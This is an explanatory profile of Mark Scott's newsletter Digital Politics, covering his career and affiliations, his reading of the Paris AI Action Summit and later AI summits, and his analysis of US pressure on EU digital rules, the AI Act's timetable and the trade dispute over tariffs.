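# Mark Scott's Digital Politics newsletter on AI policy

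## What is Digital Politics, and who writes it?

*Digital Politics* is an independent email newsletter about how governments regulate and promote digital technology. Mark Scott, formerly chief technology correspondent at the news outlet POLITICO, has written it since 2024. He covers social media rules, artificial intelligence (AI), competition policy and trade, mostly in Brussels, Washington and London. One edition a month is free, and the rest go to paying subscribers. In the hundredth edition, published in June 2026, he listed what he had got wrong.

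### Career

Scott was a business reporter before he covered technology. He was a foreign correspondent at Bloomberg Businessweek, covering green technology, macroeconomics and European politics, according to the Atlantic Council (2024), the Washington think tank that later hired him. He then spent almost a decade at The New York Times, where he started as a finance reporter after the 2008 financial crisis and later became European technology correspondent. In that role, he covered Europe's response to Silicon Valley companies and its first attempts to regulate them.

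At POLITICO, Scott led the technology coverage and wrote Digital Bridge, which his staff profile, *Mark Scott*, described as a weekly newsletter about transatlantic digital policy. He was therefore already familiar with the format of *Digital Politics*, in which one writer covers, roughly once a week, what Europe and the United States want from technology companies and from each other.

He had also begun policy work while still a reporter. During a fellowship at Brown University's Information Futures Lab, he studied what data social media companies should have to share with outsiders under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on illegal content and systemic risks on online platforms. Brown University's *Mark Scott*, a profile from that period, records more than 50 in-depth interviews with health officials, policymakers, campaigners, technology executives and academics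 in North America, Europe and Australia. The project included advising regulators on improving access to the data.

Scott completed the move on 2 September 2024, when he joined the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which is known for investigating online disinformation. His job is to compare how countries regulate technology, especially in the EU. In the announcement, he said he hoped to "advance a shared vision of tech policy based on democratic values", which is more an advocate's aim than a reporter's. In February 2025 he took on a second, part-time post as contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy. In *Mark Scott Joins Tech Policy Press as Contributing Editor*, the outlet's editor, Hendrix (2025), listed his duties as advising on editorial priorities, finding new contributors and writing analysis.

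He still holds both posts. His current Atlantic Council profile, *Mark Scott*, lists him as a senior resident fellow, and Tech Policy Press lists him on its staff as a contributing editor. The Atlantic Council also lists him as a research fellow at the Centre for Digital Governance of the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin, and as an adviser to RegulAite, a University of Amsterdam project on AI policymaking.

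### What is in an issue

In *Digital Politics at 100*, the free edition of June 2026, Scott (2026) counted just under 260,000 words over 22 months, or about 2,600 words an edition and slightly more than one edition a week. The first issue therefore appeared in about August 2024, within weeks of his move to the Atlantic Council.

A free issue follows a loose pattern. Scott greets the reader in capital letters, mentions where he is or where he will be speaking, and often gives the main points in a line each. Then come a lead essay and one or more further pieces, including a "Chart of the week". The issue ends with "What I'm reading", a list of five or six links to reports and official documents. Somewhere in the middle, he lists what paying subscribers received the month before. In May 2026 that included an estimate of what "sovereign AI" would cost and a guide to the EU's latest proposals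 on technology sovereignty.

The public part of a paid edition is much shorter. For example, in the public summary of *A shift away from AI rulemaking*, from May 2025, Scott says that the drive to regulate AI has given way to a wish to harness it for economic benefit and national security. His argument for that view is behind the paywall, along with any evidence and qualifications he gives.

AI is one of several major subjects in Digital Politics. For the hundredth edition, Scott had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, chart the phrases he had used most often. Social media, artificial intelligence, the Digital Services Act and Donald Trump all ranked high.

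### How he works

Scott's essays are opinion based on reporting. A typical example is *A game plan for middle powers*, the free edition from late March 2025. "Middle powers" is his term for states such as Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom, which have sizeable markets and regional weight but must position themselves between the United States, China and the EU. He starts with Japan's AI bill, whose title refers to promoting research, development and use of AI, and which mainly requires companies to cooperate with the government's AI efforts. From this he infers that the government wants to spread AI through the economy and has little interest in restraining it. He also notes that Japan hosts the Hiroshima Process, a set of international talks on generative AI. He concludes that other countries should choose a few issues and gain influence by convening the bigger powers. Britain, in his view,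 tries to lead on online safety, AI and digital competition all at once without the economic or regulatory weight to do so.

The piece is clear and quick, and it ends with advice a minister could act on. But its evidence is thin, because Scott compares only two countries and doesn't measure what Japan gained from its approach or what Britain lost.

Some of Scott's material comes from events. He runs London meet-ups called Marked as Urgent with two other newsletter writers, Ben Whitelaw and Georgia Iacovou. In March 2025 he spoke at one about the political pressure that people who moderate content at technology companies were about to face, and the talk became the second essay in that month's free edition. He co-hosted a meet-up in Brussels that May. In *Tech policy is now industrial policy*, published in February 2026, he told readers he would be in Amsterdam and Brussels over the following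 weeks and invited them for coffee.

Neither of the free editions of March 2025 and June 2026 quotes a private conversation with an official. The evidence Scott cites in them is public, so anyone can check it. It includes the text of a bill, trade figures from the World Trade Organization, a speech by the US defence secretary and documents that Romania's security agencies declassified. What officials tell him in private may still shape his judgement of what matters, in ways that outsiders cannot check.

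Scott also makes explicit forecasts. In December 2024 he announced on Bluesky an edition on what to expect in 2025, predicting that social media oversight would become even more political, that AI lobbying would "finally start to pay off", and that the world would feel the effects of politicians' ignorance about technology. *What will happen in tech policy during 2026?* (Scott, 2026) has forecasts for the next year, but leaves out those he thought too obvious, such as more quarrels between Washington and Brussels. The 2025 forecast about social media oversight would probably hold in any year. All three forecasts for that year are hard to score, at least as he worded them on Bluesky, because he gave no probabilities and didn't say what would count as a miss.

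### The limits he admits

Scott publicly reviews his own record, which few commentators do. The June 2026 edition covers five subjects he thinks he got wrong: US policy toward China, social media bans for children, AI regulation, the 2024 Romanian presidential election and British digital policy.

Scott's broadest admission concerns AI regulation. "I have a bias toward Western digital policymaking," he wrote, explaining that he spends much of his time on the inner workings of Brussels, London and Washington. As a result, he had underrated the AI rules taking shape in countries such as Brazil, Japan and Singapore. He acknowledged that his correction still leaves out India and parts of Africa.

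Scott showed this bias even though he knew about these laws. Fifteen months earlier, he had devoted most of a lead essay to Japan and remarked in passing that South Korea's AI proposals looked like a copy of the EU's. He seems to have treated the mood in Western capitals as the global trend and interpreted developments elsewhere to fit. His claims about "global" AI policy therefore need more caution than his claims about Brussels, where he has years of reporting experience.

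### Money and affiliations

Subscriptions pay for at least part of the newsletter. In June 2026 Scott offered new subscribers a permanent rate of $80 a year. He has also taken sponsorship. The March 2025 edition carried two messages from Microsoft, labelled as such, promoting a white paper on abusive AI-generated content and on how the EU could use its existing rules against it. One appeared in the middle of the essay on Japan's AI bill. At the end, Scott asked other potential sponsors to get in touch.

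The sponsorship matters because Microsoft has a direct stake in European AI rules. There is no sign in that edition that the company bought more than the space, and Scott's own text does not mention Microsoft. The June 2026 edition has no sponsor's message.

His other roles probably matter more, because they bear on what he thinks good policy looks like. At the Atlantic Council he works on projects linked to the DSA and to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. At Brown he advised on implementing the DSA's data-access rules, and he has since argued in the newsletter for wider access. He is therefore assessing laws that he has spent years trying to make work. He can still be critical, and in June 2026 he referred to "Europe's stuttering digital rulebook". His think-tank writing can sound warmer. In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's DFRLab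 published his paper on EU rules for AI and health data, with a summary that credits the EU with "a more secure and trusted framework for innovation".

Tech Policy Press gets most of its money from grants. Its funders in 2025 included the MacArthur, Ford and Knight foundations, the Omidyar Network and Reset.tech, and it received a donation from DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. The outlet says donors have no influence on its editorial decisions.

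The last interest is a public appointment to a committee that advises Ofcom, the British communications regulator, on misinformation and disinformation. The UK's Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, requires it to keep this committee. Ofcom (2025) named Scott as one of five new members for a three-year term from 1 May 2025, and he told his readers about the first meeting beforehand. It is unclear whether he still has the seat. Ofcom's *Online Information Advisory Committee* (2024), as updated in April 2025, gave his term as running to 30 April 2028, but by August 2026 Ofcom listed only the other four. The later list may be incomplete, because it also lacks the chair required by law. In the June 2026 edition, Scott is scathing about successive British governments' digital policy but mentions neither Ofcom nor his appointment.

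### The EU laws he writes about

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, about when *Digital Politics* began. Like most EU laws, it involved three institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend the draft. It becomes law only once both approve the same text, so a Commission proposal doesn't change anyone's legal duties by itself. After adoption, the Commission enforces some laws, or parts of them, and national authorities enforce the rest.

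The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a short list of practices, including:

- social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- manipulative techniques that cause significant harm
- the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

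The Act permits high-risk AI systems, but under strict duties. These systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores people's creditworthiness, marks exams or helps assess asylum claims. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, can also count as high-risk. Providers must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it.

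Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university, reported that rules on labelling took effect on 2 August 2026. They require that users be told when they are dealing with AI, and that generated text, images and audio carry a machine-readable mark.

The original timetable spread all this over three years.

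| Date | What the AI Act originally scheduled |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those on labelling and on high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate |

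The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays some of these dates and simplifies parts of the Act.

Scott refers constantly to two other laws and a report. The DSA, adopted in 2022, makes online platforms act on illegal content and requires the largest to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, such as risks to elections. The DMA, from the same year, limits how the largest platforms can use their position against competitors, for example by barring them from ranking their own services above rivals'. The Draghi report, which former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi wrote for the Commission in September 2024, warned that Europe was falling behind the United States in productivity and innovation, partly because of the burden of EU regulation.

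## What did Scott conclude from the Paris AI Action Summit?

Scott attended the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and concluded that governments now cared more about the economic gains from AI than about its dangers, a view he had largely reached before he arrived. The summit was the third in a series of international meetings on AI, after Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The Bletchley meeting was about AI safety, which in these debates means preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

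### The case he made beforehand

Scott set out his argument in *What you need to know about France's AI Action Summit*, the free edition of early February 2025, beginning with the earlier summits. At Bletchley, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had stressed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In Seoul, the hosts added "inclusivity" and "innovation" to the agenda. Scott expected France to concentrate on innovation and treat safety as part of a general discussion of governance.

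One reason, in his account, was that the French government worried more about a few companies gaining control of AI, including the infrastructure needed to build the next generation of systems. It proposed "public interest AI", meaning AI based on open-source technology and community projects, as a counterweight to Silicon Valley.

The other reason was money. France had an AI industry to promote, including the start-up Mistral and research centres in Lyon and Toulouse, and the summit's programme had a business day at Station F, a large start-up centre in Paris. Scott called the summit "a roadshow for Macron to drum up foreign direct investment". He also suggested that President Emmanuel Macron, who was in political trouble at home, wanted to look like a world leader on AI.

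French officials explained why they dropped "safety" from the summit's name. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy on AI, said that talk of safety tends to focus on risks and so "prevent people from being on the front foot", according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*. She added that after two summits the hosts wanted to show they were not just meeting for the sake of it. Her remarks support Scott's prediction about safety but aren't evidence either way on foreign investment.

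Scott also doubted that France meant what it said about regulation. Its stated aims for the summit included "adequate regulation", yet Macron had tried to weaken the AI Act late in the negotiations. After the summit, Scott said in GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* that France paid "lip service" to AI rules and wanted only those that would help French companies compete. GZERO Media likewise describes the French effort in the AI Act negotiations as an attempt to help domestic firms such as Mistral.

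Scott concluded that the summit's final statement "won't be worth much". It would be voluntary, and he expected governments to put AI oversight "on the back burner" in 2025 to stay competitive, even in the EU and South Korea, which had already passed comprehensive AI laws. He also offered a kinder reading, in which France was building AI products on good principles while others only talked about oversight.

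### What happened in Paris

US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that an earlier conference had focused on safety and that he was there to discuss opportunities, as Table.Media's *Vance does not sign final declaration* (2025) reported. He also complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

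Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, defended the AI Act, but mostly as a convenience for business. In the recording used in the Tech Policy Press podcast *Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit*, she said the Act gave companies one set of rules for 450 million people instead of 27 national sets. She then promised to cut red tape. DW, the German broadcaster, noted that she used the words "rules" and "regulations" only once but often mentioned innovation and investment.

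Von der Leyen also announced €50 billion through a Commission programme called InvestAI, on top of €150 billion already pledged by companies and investors. Scott described the €50 billion as public funding for AI infrastructure and said companies would invest their €150 billion over five years. Von der Leyen said more cautiously that the Commission aimed to mobilize the combined €200 billion. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reported that Macron had separately announced €109 billion of private investment in France. All these figures were promises about future spending, so they are better evidence of what leaders wanted to be seen doing than of what Europe would build.

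Scott published his conclusions on 11 February in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). He acknowledged growing tension between the United States and the EU over how to police AI, but he thought both now wanted AI to bring economic growth and a lead over competitors. His best evidence for Europe was Macron's promise to "simplify" its approach and his statement that "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world". Scott concluded that competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers everywhere.

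Scott read the speeches well, since anyone who had listened only to the quarrel would have expected Brussels to defend its rules more firmly than it did. But the EU and the United States still differed greatly in policy despite their shared aim, because the EU had a binding AI law in force and the United States did not. Vance treated such rules as an obstacle to growth, while von der Leyen said AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe". Scott's account is therefore more useful for predicting which way Brussels would move than how far.

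Parts of the article are careless. Scott wrote that the AI Act "bans specific 'high-risk' uses", which confuses high-risk systems with the practices the Act prohibits. He also attributed the change partly to "new leadership" in Brussels, but von der Leyen had been Commission president since 2019, and her first Commission proposed the Act. He missed the more interesting fact that she had changed her emphasis.

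He also overstated the contrast with the past. He wrote that AI policy had "until recently, focused almost exclusively on safety", although only days earlier he had told his readers that Seoul broadened the agenda. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also described a move away from "an exclusive focus on safety". The history in Scott's newsletter is more accurate, with the agenda widening in Seoul and Paris going much further.

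### The declaration

Around 60 countries, including China, signed the final text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, but the United States and Britain refused.

Scott wrote that safety was "baked into" this statement. *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as published by Digital Watch, says the summit's approach will enable AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". It also lists safety among its priorities, commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on it, and notes the voluntary commitments made there. However, it adds no new commitment on severe risks, does not say what would count as a dangerous system, and covers only civil uses of AI. Scott's earlier word, "also-ran", fits the text better than "baked into".

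The two governments refused for different reasons, which Scott's article does not explain. Jackson (2025) reported in *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* that the British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Judging by Vance's speech, the United States objected to international constraints on AI companies.

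Scott's preview did not predict the biggest news of the summit, the refusal to sign, but his explicit forecasts were more accurate.

| Scott's forecast, early February 2025 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| India would probably host the next summit, in early 2026 | New Delhi hosted it in February 2026 | Right |
| The statement would support human rights, openness, and innovation that a few firms do not dominate, and would address AI's environmental and social effects | The text covers all of these | Right |
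| It would at least mention governance and regulation | It supports international cooperation on governance but commits nobody to regulate | Mostly right |
| Safety would be a minor theme | The text mentions it several times without new commitments | Right |
| The EU would put AI oversight on the back burner in 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models began on time in August; in November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delays other rules | Partly right |
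| South Korea would do the same | Its AI law took effect in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines | Mostly wrong |

Scott's successful forecasts were the easier ones to make. India was already co-hosting the Paris summit, and he based his forecast of the statement on what French officials had been saying publicly for months. His forecast about the EU was harder and more valuable because the AI Act's original timetable was still in place in February 2025.

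There is no clear way to test Scott's claim that the statement would be worth little. The closest thing to a practical result was Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI that launched at the summit with about $400 million. According to Computer Weekly, it aims to widen access to good datasets, pay for open-source tools and measure AI's social and environmental effects. Scott had told readers to watch for this kind of project. Its budget was tiny compared with the investment pledges, which supports his view of what the hosts cared about most.

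### What he thinks about existential risk

Scott wrote that Macron's government, unlike Sunak's, had not "fallen completely" for the belief that existential risk is the main long-term danger from AI. He was describing the French view, but the word "fallen" suggests that Scott himself thinks Sunak was wrong to rank that risk first. He does not say that AI could never cause a catastrophe, and he gives no probability or argument about how advanced systems might behave.

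Scott also gave Sunak some credit, writing that Britain "may have gone too hard" on safety but had at least brought countries together, including China, to discuss the "doomsday scenarios". He complained that the Paris summit had given up that purpose for trade promotion. So he seems to want governments to discuss existential risk, but to doubt that it should come first.

Scott attributed to the French government the view that concentrated power is the greater threat. He shares some of the concern. In the same edition, he wrote in his discussion of the Euro stack that relying on a small number of companies was "not sustainable", whether or not they were American, but he did not say that this was worse than losing control of AI.

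People who were more worried about severe risks judged the summit more harshly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity" in a statement on 11 February. He expected AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. On that timetable, governments could not safely spend a year's summit on other subjects. He wanted them to address the use of AI to make weapons and the danger of systems acting outside human control. His company sells advanced AI and presents itself as careful, so he had an interest in how governments framed the problem, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. If such systems were only a year or two away, even someone who thought catastrophe unlikely had good reason to oppose delay.

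Scott and Amodei could therefore agree that the Paris summit was a missed opportunity, but they disagreed about what had been lost. Scott mainly regretted the loss of a forum for governing AI in the public interest, with extreme risks as one item on the agenda, while Amodei considered those risks urgent. Scott never addressed how soon dangerous capabilities might arrive in his writing on the summit, and this is the largest gap in his treatment of AI safety. Without a view on that, he had little basis for saying that Britain had overemphasized extreme risks.

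### From New Delhi back to Paris

The next summit moved further in the direction Scott had described. India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, drew 600,000 people, and its declaration had 92 signatories, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Taking stock*. The official themes were infrastructure, computing power and fair access to AI. Scott called the summit "more trade show than policymaking" when he listed February's paid editions in *Postcard from Brussels*, his free edition of March 2026. His debrief on the summit is behind the paywall, so his reasons are not public.

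Others had the same impression. *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, published by the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, pointed out that the Indian summit had set a Guinness World Record for pledges to an AI responsibility campaign. It also quoted a Fortune report that Paris had begun the shift "from governance to commerce".

But New Delhi produced at least one diplomatic result. The United States endorsed the declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) took this as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance of AI. It also agreed that the agenda had moved from safety towards adoption and development. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Singh and Ravindran (2026) disputed the idea that India had set aside the risks of the most advanced AI. The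 disagreement is partly about how to judge a summit's focus, since a summit can include serious work on safety and still emphasise other topics.

In November 2026, Macron hosted another diplomatic meeting on AI, which returned the focus to safety. About 50 people took part in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. Macron now spoke of "real risks" to security, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. He said participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) restored the word "safety", which France had dropped from the summit's title 21 months earlier.

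The text still promotes growth. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the version on the Dutch government's website, opens with a paragraph praising AI as a driver of economic, scientific and social progress. It then says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies that signed promised shutdown mechanisms. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Mistral's interests had seemed to shape French policy in 2025.

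The commitments are weak, however. The call provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said it lacked teeth. Only six countries and ten companies signed, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. By comparison, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, supported the 2023 Bletchley declaration.

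Scott was right about the direction of the summits through early 2026, but his "North Star" was less fixed than he suggested. In February 2025 he said AI safety would "continue to play a role", but he did not suggest it might lead the agenda again so soon. So far it has led the agenda only outside the main summit series, among a much smaller group of states. Switzerland will host the next summit in that series in 2027, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. Libnanews reported in *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 the same year. That would put the subject before the United States and China again.

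## How does Scott explain US AI policy and Washington's pressure on European digital rules?

In Scott's account, the second Trump administration wants American technology companies to grow and sees regulation, at home or in Europe, as an obstacle. He has written fairly little about US AI policy and much more about the quarrel with Brussels. He predicted that Washington would target the EU's competition law and national taxes on digital services, and would retaliate by penalizing goods such as wine and cars. By July 2026, the dispute looked much as he had predicted.

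### Deregulation, up to a point

According to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, President Trump rescinded Biden-era AI policies within days of his inauguration in January 2025, saying they had stifled innovation, and ordered an action plan. The plan came out on 23 July with three executive orders. Jones (2025), in *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump's AI agenda*, wrote that it focused on deregulation and industry growth to help the United States compete with China.

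State laws were harder to remove. A large legislative package in Congress at first included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the proposal soon collapsed, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* recounts. In December Trump tried an executive order instead. According to the law firm Cooley's *Showdown*, the order tells the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, but does not itself override any. States with laws on that list could lose federal money for broadband and infrastructure. Populists in Trump's movement tried at the last minute to shape the order and failed, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

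Scott discusses neither the plan nor the December order in his free editions of March and June 2026. In May 2025 he dismissed Washington's output as a "wider morass of nothingness on tech", apart from the Take It Down Act, a law against intimate images shared without consent. That was a fair description of Congress, but the White House did more than the phrase suggests, even if much of its work was removing existing measures.

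"Deregulatory" described US AI policy less accurately in 2026. That spring the White House considered an executive order to set up a working group on AI oversight, which would examine "a formal government review process" for new models before release. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press commentary, relayed three explanations for the change from The Verge. Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking, had alarmed national security officials; other countries had begun writing their own rules; and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had led Trump's AI policy, had lost that role in March. A Bloomberg columnist objected that technology executives would sit on the group and write the rules meant to police them.

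In September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. None of this created a legal duty, so US federal law remained about as permissive as before. But the government now wants outside auditors in AI companies, which is some way from its position in early 2025.

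Scott missed this change in his June 2026 review of his errors. He still named Washington among the capitals where AI rulemaking had "taken a back seat" and did not mention the White House debate.

The government still intervened in companies' affairs despite its light regulation. Scott noted in his March 2026 reading list that it had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems. The company had refused to let the government use its technology for domestic surveillance of Americans or to power unmanned military equipment. Scott didn't comment on how the order fitted with a hands-off policy.

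### Why he expected tariffs on goods

Scott argues that a US president who wanted to hurt Europe would gain little from taxing European digital services, because hardly any European company sells them to Americans on a large scale. Taxing goods such as German cars and French wine would hurt much more. The United States sells more services to the EU than it buys, and technology accounts for a sizeable part of those sales, but it buys more goods from the EU than it sells.

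He first gave figures for this in April 2025, in *Why Europe's Digital Rules Should Not be Part of the Trade War*, and returned to the subject that August, in *Trump Squares Off with Brussels Over its Digital Rulebook*, and in March 2026, but the three versions do not match.

| Scott's article | US goods deficit with the EU | US services surplus with the EU | Size of the goods gap compared with the services gap |
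|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $173 billion | $120 billion | 1.4 times |
| August 2025 | $235.9 billion | $88.6 billion | 2.7 times |
| March 2026 | No figure | No figure | "Almost identical" |

The April pair is close to the European Commission's 2023 figures of €157 billion and €109 billion, converted into dollars. The August pair covers 2024 and appears to come from American statistics. Neither pair supports the phrase "almost identical". In March 2026 Scott also wrote of a surplus in digital services, but his earlier figures cover all services, including finance.

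The mistake barely affects his conclusion. A tariff applies to everything a country imports, so the trade balance is only a rough guide to how much harm a tariff can do. Europe is vulnerable to tariffs because it sells the United States many physical goods, which customs officers can tax at the border. Digital trade is harder to tax. As Scott noted in March 2025, negotiations at the World Trade Organization had mostly exempted "electronic transmissions" from duties.

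By the same reasoning, Europe has the opposite incentive, because American digital services are the easiest target for its retaliation. Scott wrote in March 2026 that the EU had retaliatory measures ready, including heavy tariffs and, in the worst case, bans on some digital services across the continent.

### From Turnberry to the Google fine

In April 2025 Trump suspended most of his new tariffs for 90 days, and the EU suspended its planned 25 percent tariff on $23 billion of American goods. Some in Brussels talked of using the EU's digital laws against Silicon Valley instead. Scott argued that this misunderstood the laws, which were meant to protect people in the EU and open its market to competition. For the same reason, he thought the EU should not trade them away to avoid a tariff.

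Trump and von der Leyen reached a deal that July at Turnberry, Trump's golf resort in Scotland. It set a 15 percent US tariff on most European goods. Burwell and Propp (2026) observed in *Digital sovereignty* that it addressed digital issues in only limited ways. In late August, days after the two sides published the details, Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. A Commission spokeswoman replied that regulating economic activity in Europe was the EU's "sovereign right".

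Scott thought the EU would resist US pressure, partly because American technology companies had little support there. In the talks over goods, member states had lobbied for exemptions for their own industries, which weakened the Commission's negotiating position. He saw no such lobbying over technology, except perhaps from Ireland and Luxembourg, where many of the companies have their European headquarters.

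But this is hard to reconcile with his other argument. If the penalty for a digital rule is a tariff on wine or cars, winemakers and carmakers have a reason to lobby against the rule, whatever they think of Google. Burwell and Propp report that in November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, openly linked a possible agreement on steel and aluminium tariffs to the removal of EU digital regulation.

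On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down about 60 percent of Trump's tariffs, by Scott's count. Scott described the Turnberry deal, which the European Parliament had refused to ratify, as "on life support". He expected the administration to turn to Section 301 investigations, which can lead to tariffs if the US Trade Representative finds that another country's practices are unfair to American business. He strongly expected investigations of the DMA and of digital services taxes, which governments charge on the revenue that large digital companies earn in their countries.

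His reasons were practical. Earlier administrations of both parties had objected to these measures, the measures met the legal test for an investigation, and technology companies would lobby for one. He thought the companies cared less about online safety law, although the White House attacked it more loudly.

In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. France, which has had a 3 percent digital services tax since 2019, faced the same tariff on its wine and champagne.

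*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July that members of Congress wanted a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and the DSA. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day Trump announced an investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU. He also said the penalties would be "entirely reversed", according to *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026). It is unclear whether the Trade Representative formally opened a case afterwards.

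Scott had named the DMA almost five months before it prompted Trump's July announcement, though he thought then that specific investigations were "still a long way" from starting. His prediction about taxes was less accurate, because Trump threatened countries over them separately and the July announcement was about fines. Scott had also expected the digital investigations to be Washington's response to the Supreme Court, but the administration's main response was to use Section 301 to put tariffs on more than 60 countries for failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour.

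His expectation about goods seems to match the threats made so far. A trade specialist, Yan Guangpu, made much the same point in 冯 (2026), *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He said Section 301 tends to open "another battlefield", so the European exporters who suffer may have nothing to do with technology.

### The American case and the European reply

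The US government's central complaint is that Europe discriminates against American companies. In late 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accused the EU and some member states of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service providers. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expanded on this complaint on the day of the Google fine, in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026).

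Greer argued that the Commission's recent DMA actions on Android and Google Search endangered users' privacy and security and amounted to forced technology transfer. He said Google's fines alone added up to more than 2 percent of the EU's budget, a larger "contribution" than many member states make, though he did not specify which fines or what period he was counting. He also pointed to a record state-backed loan for Airbus as evidence that the EU targets the most competitive American companies. He added that Washington wanted to settle its concerns through talks, but that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire".

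The administration also objects to the DSA as a restriction on Americans' First Amendment rights, a claim Scott calls unfounded. He sees the censorship charge as "red meat" for a political audience and thinks competition rules and taxes cost the companies more. In a paid edition from February 2026, Scott argued that US attacks on Europe's online safety regime "are not really about" that regime, but only this summary is public.

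The Commission replies that it enforces its own laws in its own market against whoever breaks them. It had published its reasons for fining Google, 冯 reports, although Trump said it had given no explanation. It found that Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services better placement in search results, and that it restricted app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside its app store. Google had 60 days to comply or face further fines. A Google spokesman said the company had worked hard to follow the DMA.

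Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has also disputed that the two systems are far apart. In Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026), she pointed to policing by American courts. Scott made a similar argument a year earlier, noting that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission had brought their own competition cases against some of the same companies.

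Scott mostly sides with Brussels on whether EU digital rules discriminate against American companies. He acknowledged in April 2025 that enforcement had fallen mainly on American companies but said this was because they were the largest, and that the EU had also investigated ByteDance and Alibaba. His own reporting made the American complaint harder to dismiss in March 2026. After two weeks of conversations in Brussels, he wrote that officials wanted to use the DMA to speed up digital sovereignty, meaning less reliance on foreign technology, and to "more aggressively hobble US tech firms". He thought the plan was naive because officials underestimated how much consumers gain when one company bundles services. He did not revisit his 2025 claim that the laws were chiefly an internal EU matter.

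That doesn't make the Google decision protectionist, since the app developers who want to advertise a lower price may well be American. But some of the law's supporters plainly hope it will help European companies at the expense of American ones, and US officials are right about that.

### How far the AI Act was a target

The AI Act played a small part in the trade dispute. In April 2025, Scott listed it with the DSA and the DMA among the laws Europe might use against American companies, and explained that it allows fines of up to 7 percent of global turnover for prohibited practices. Vice President Vance had attacked European AI regulation in Paris that February.

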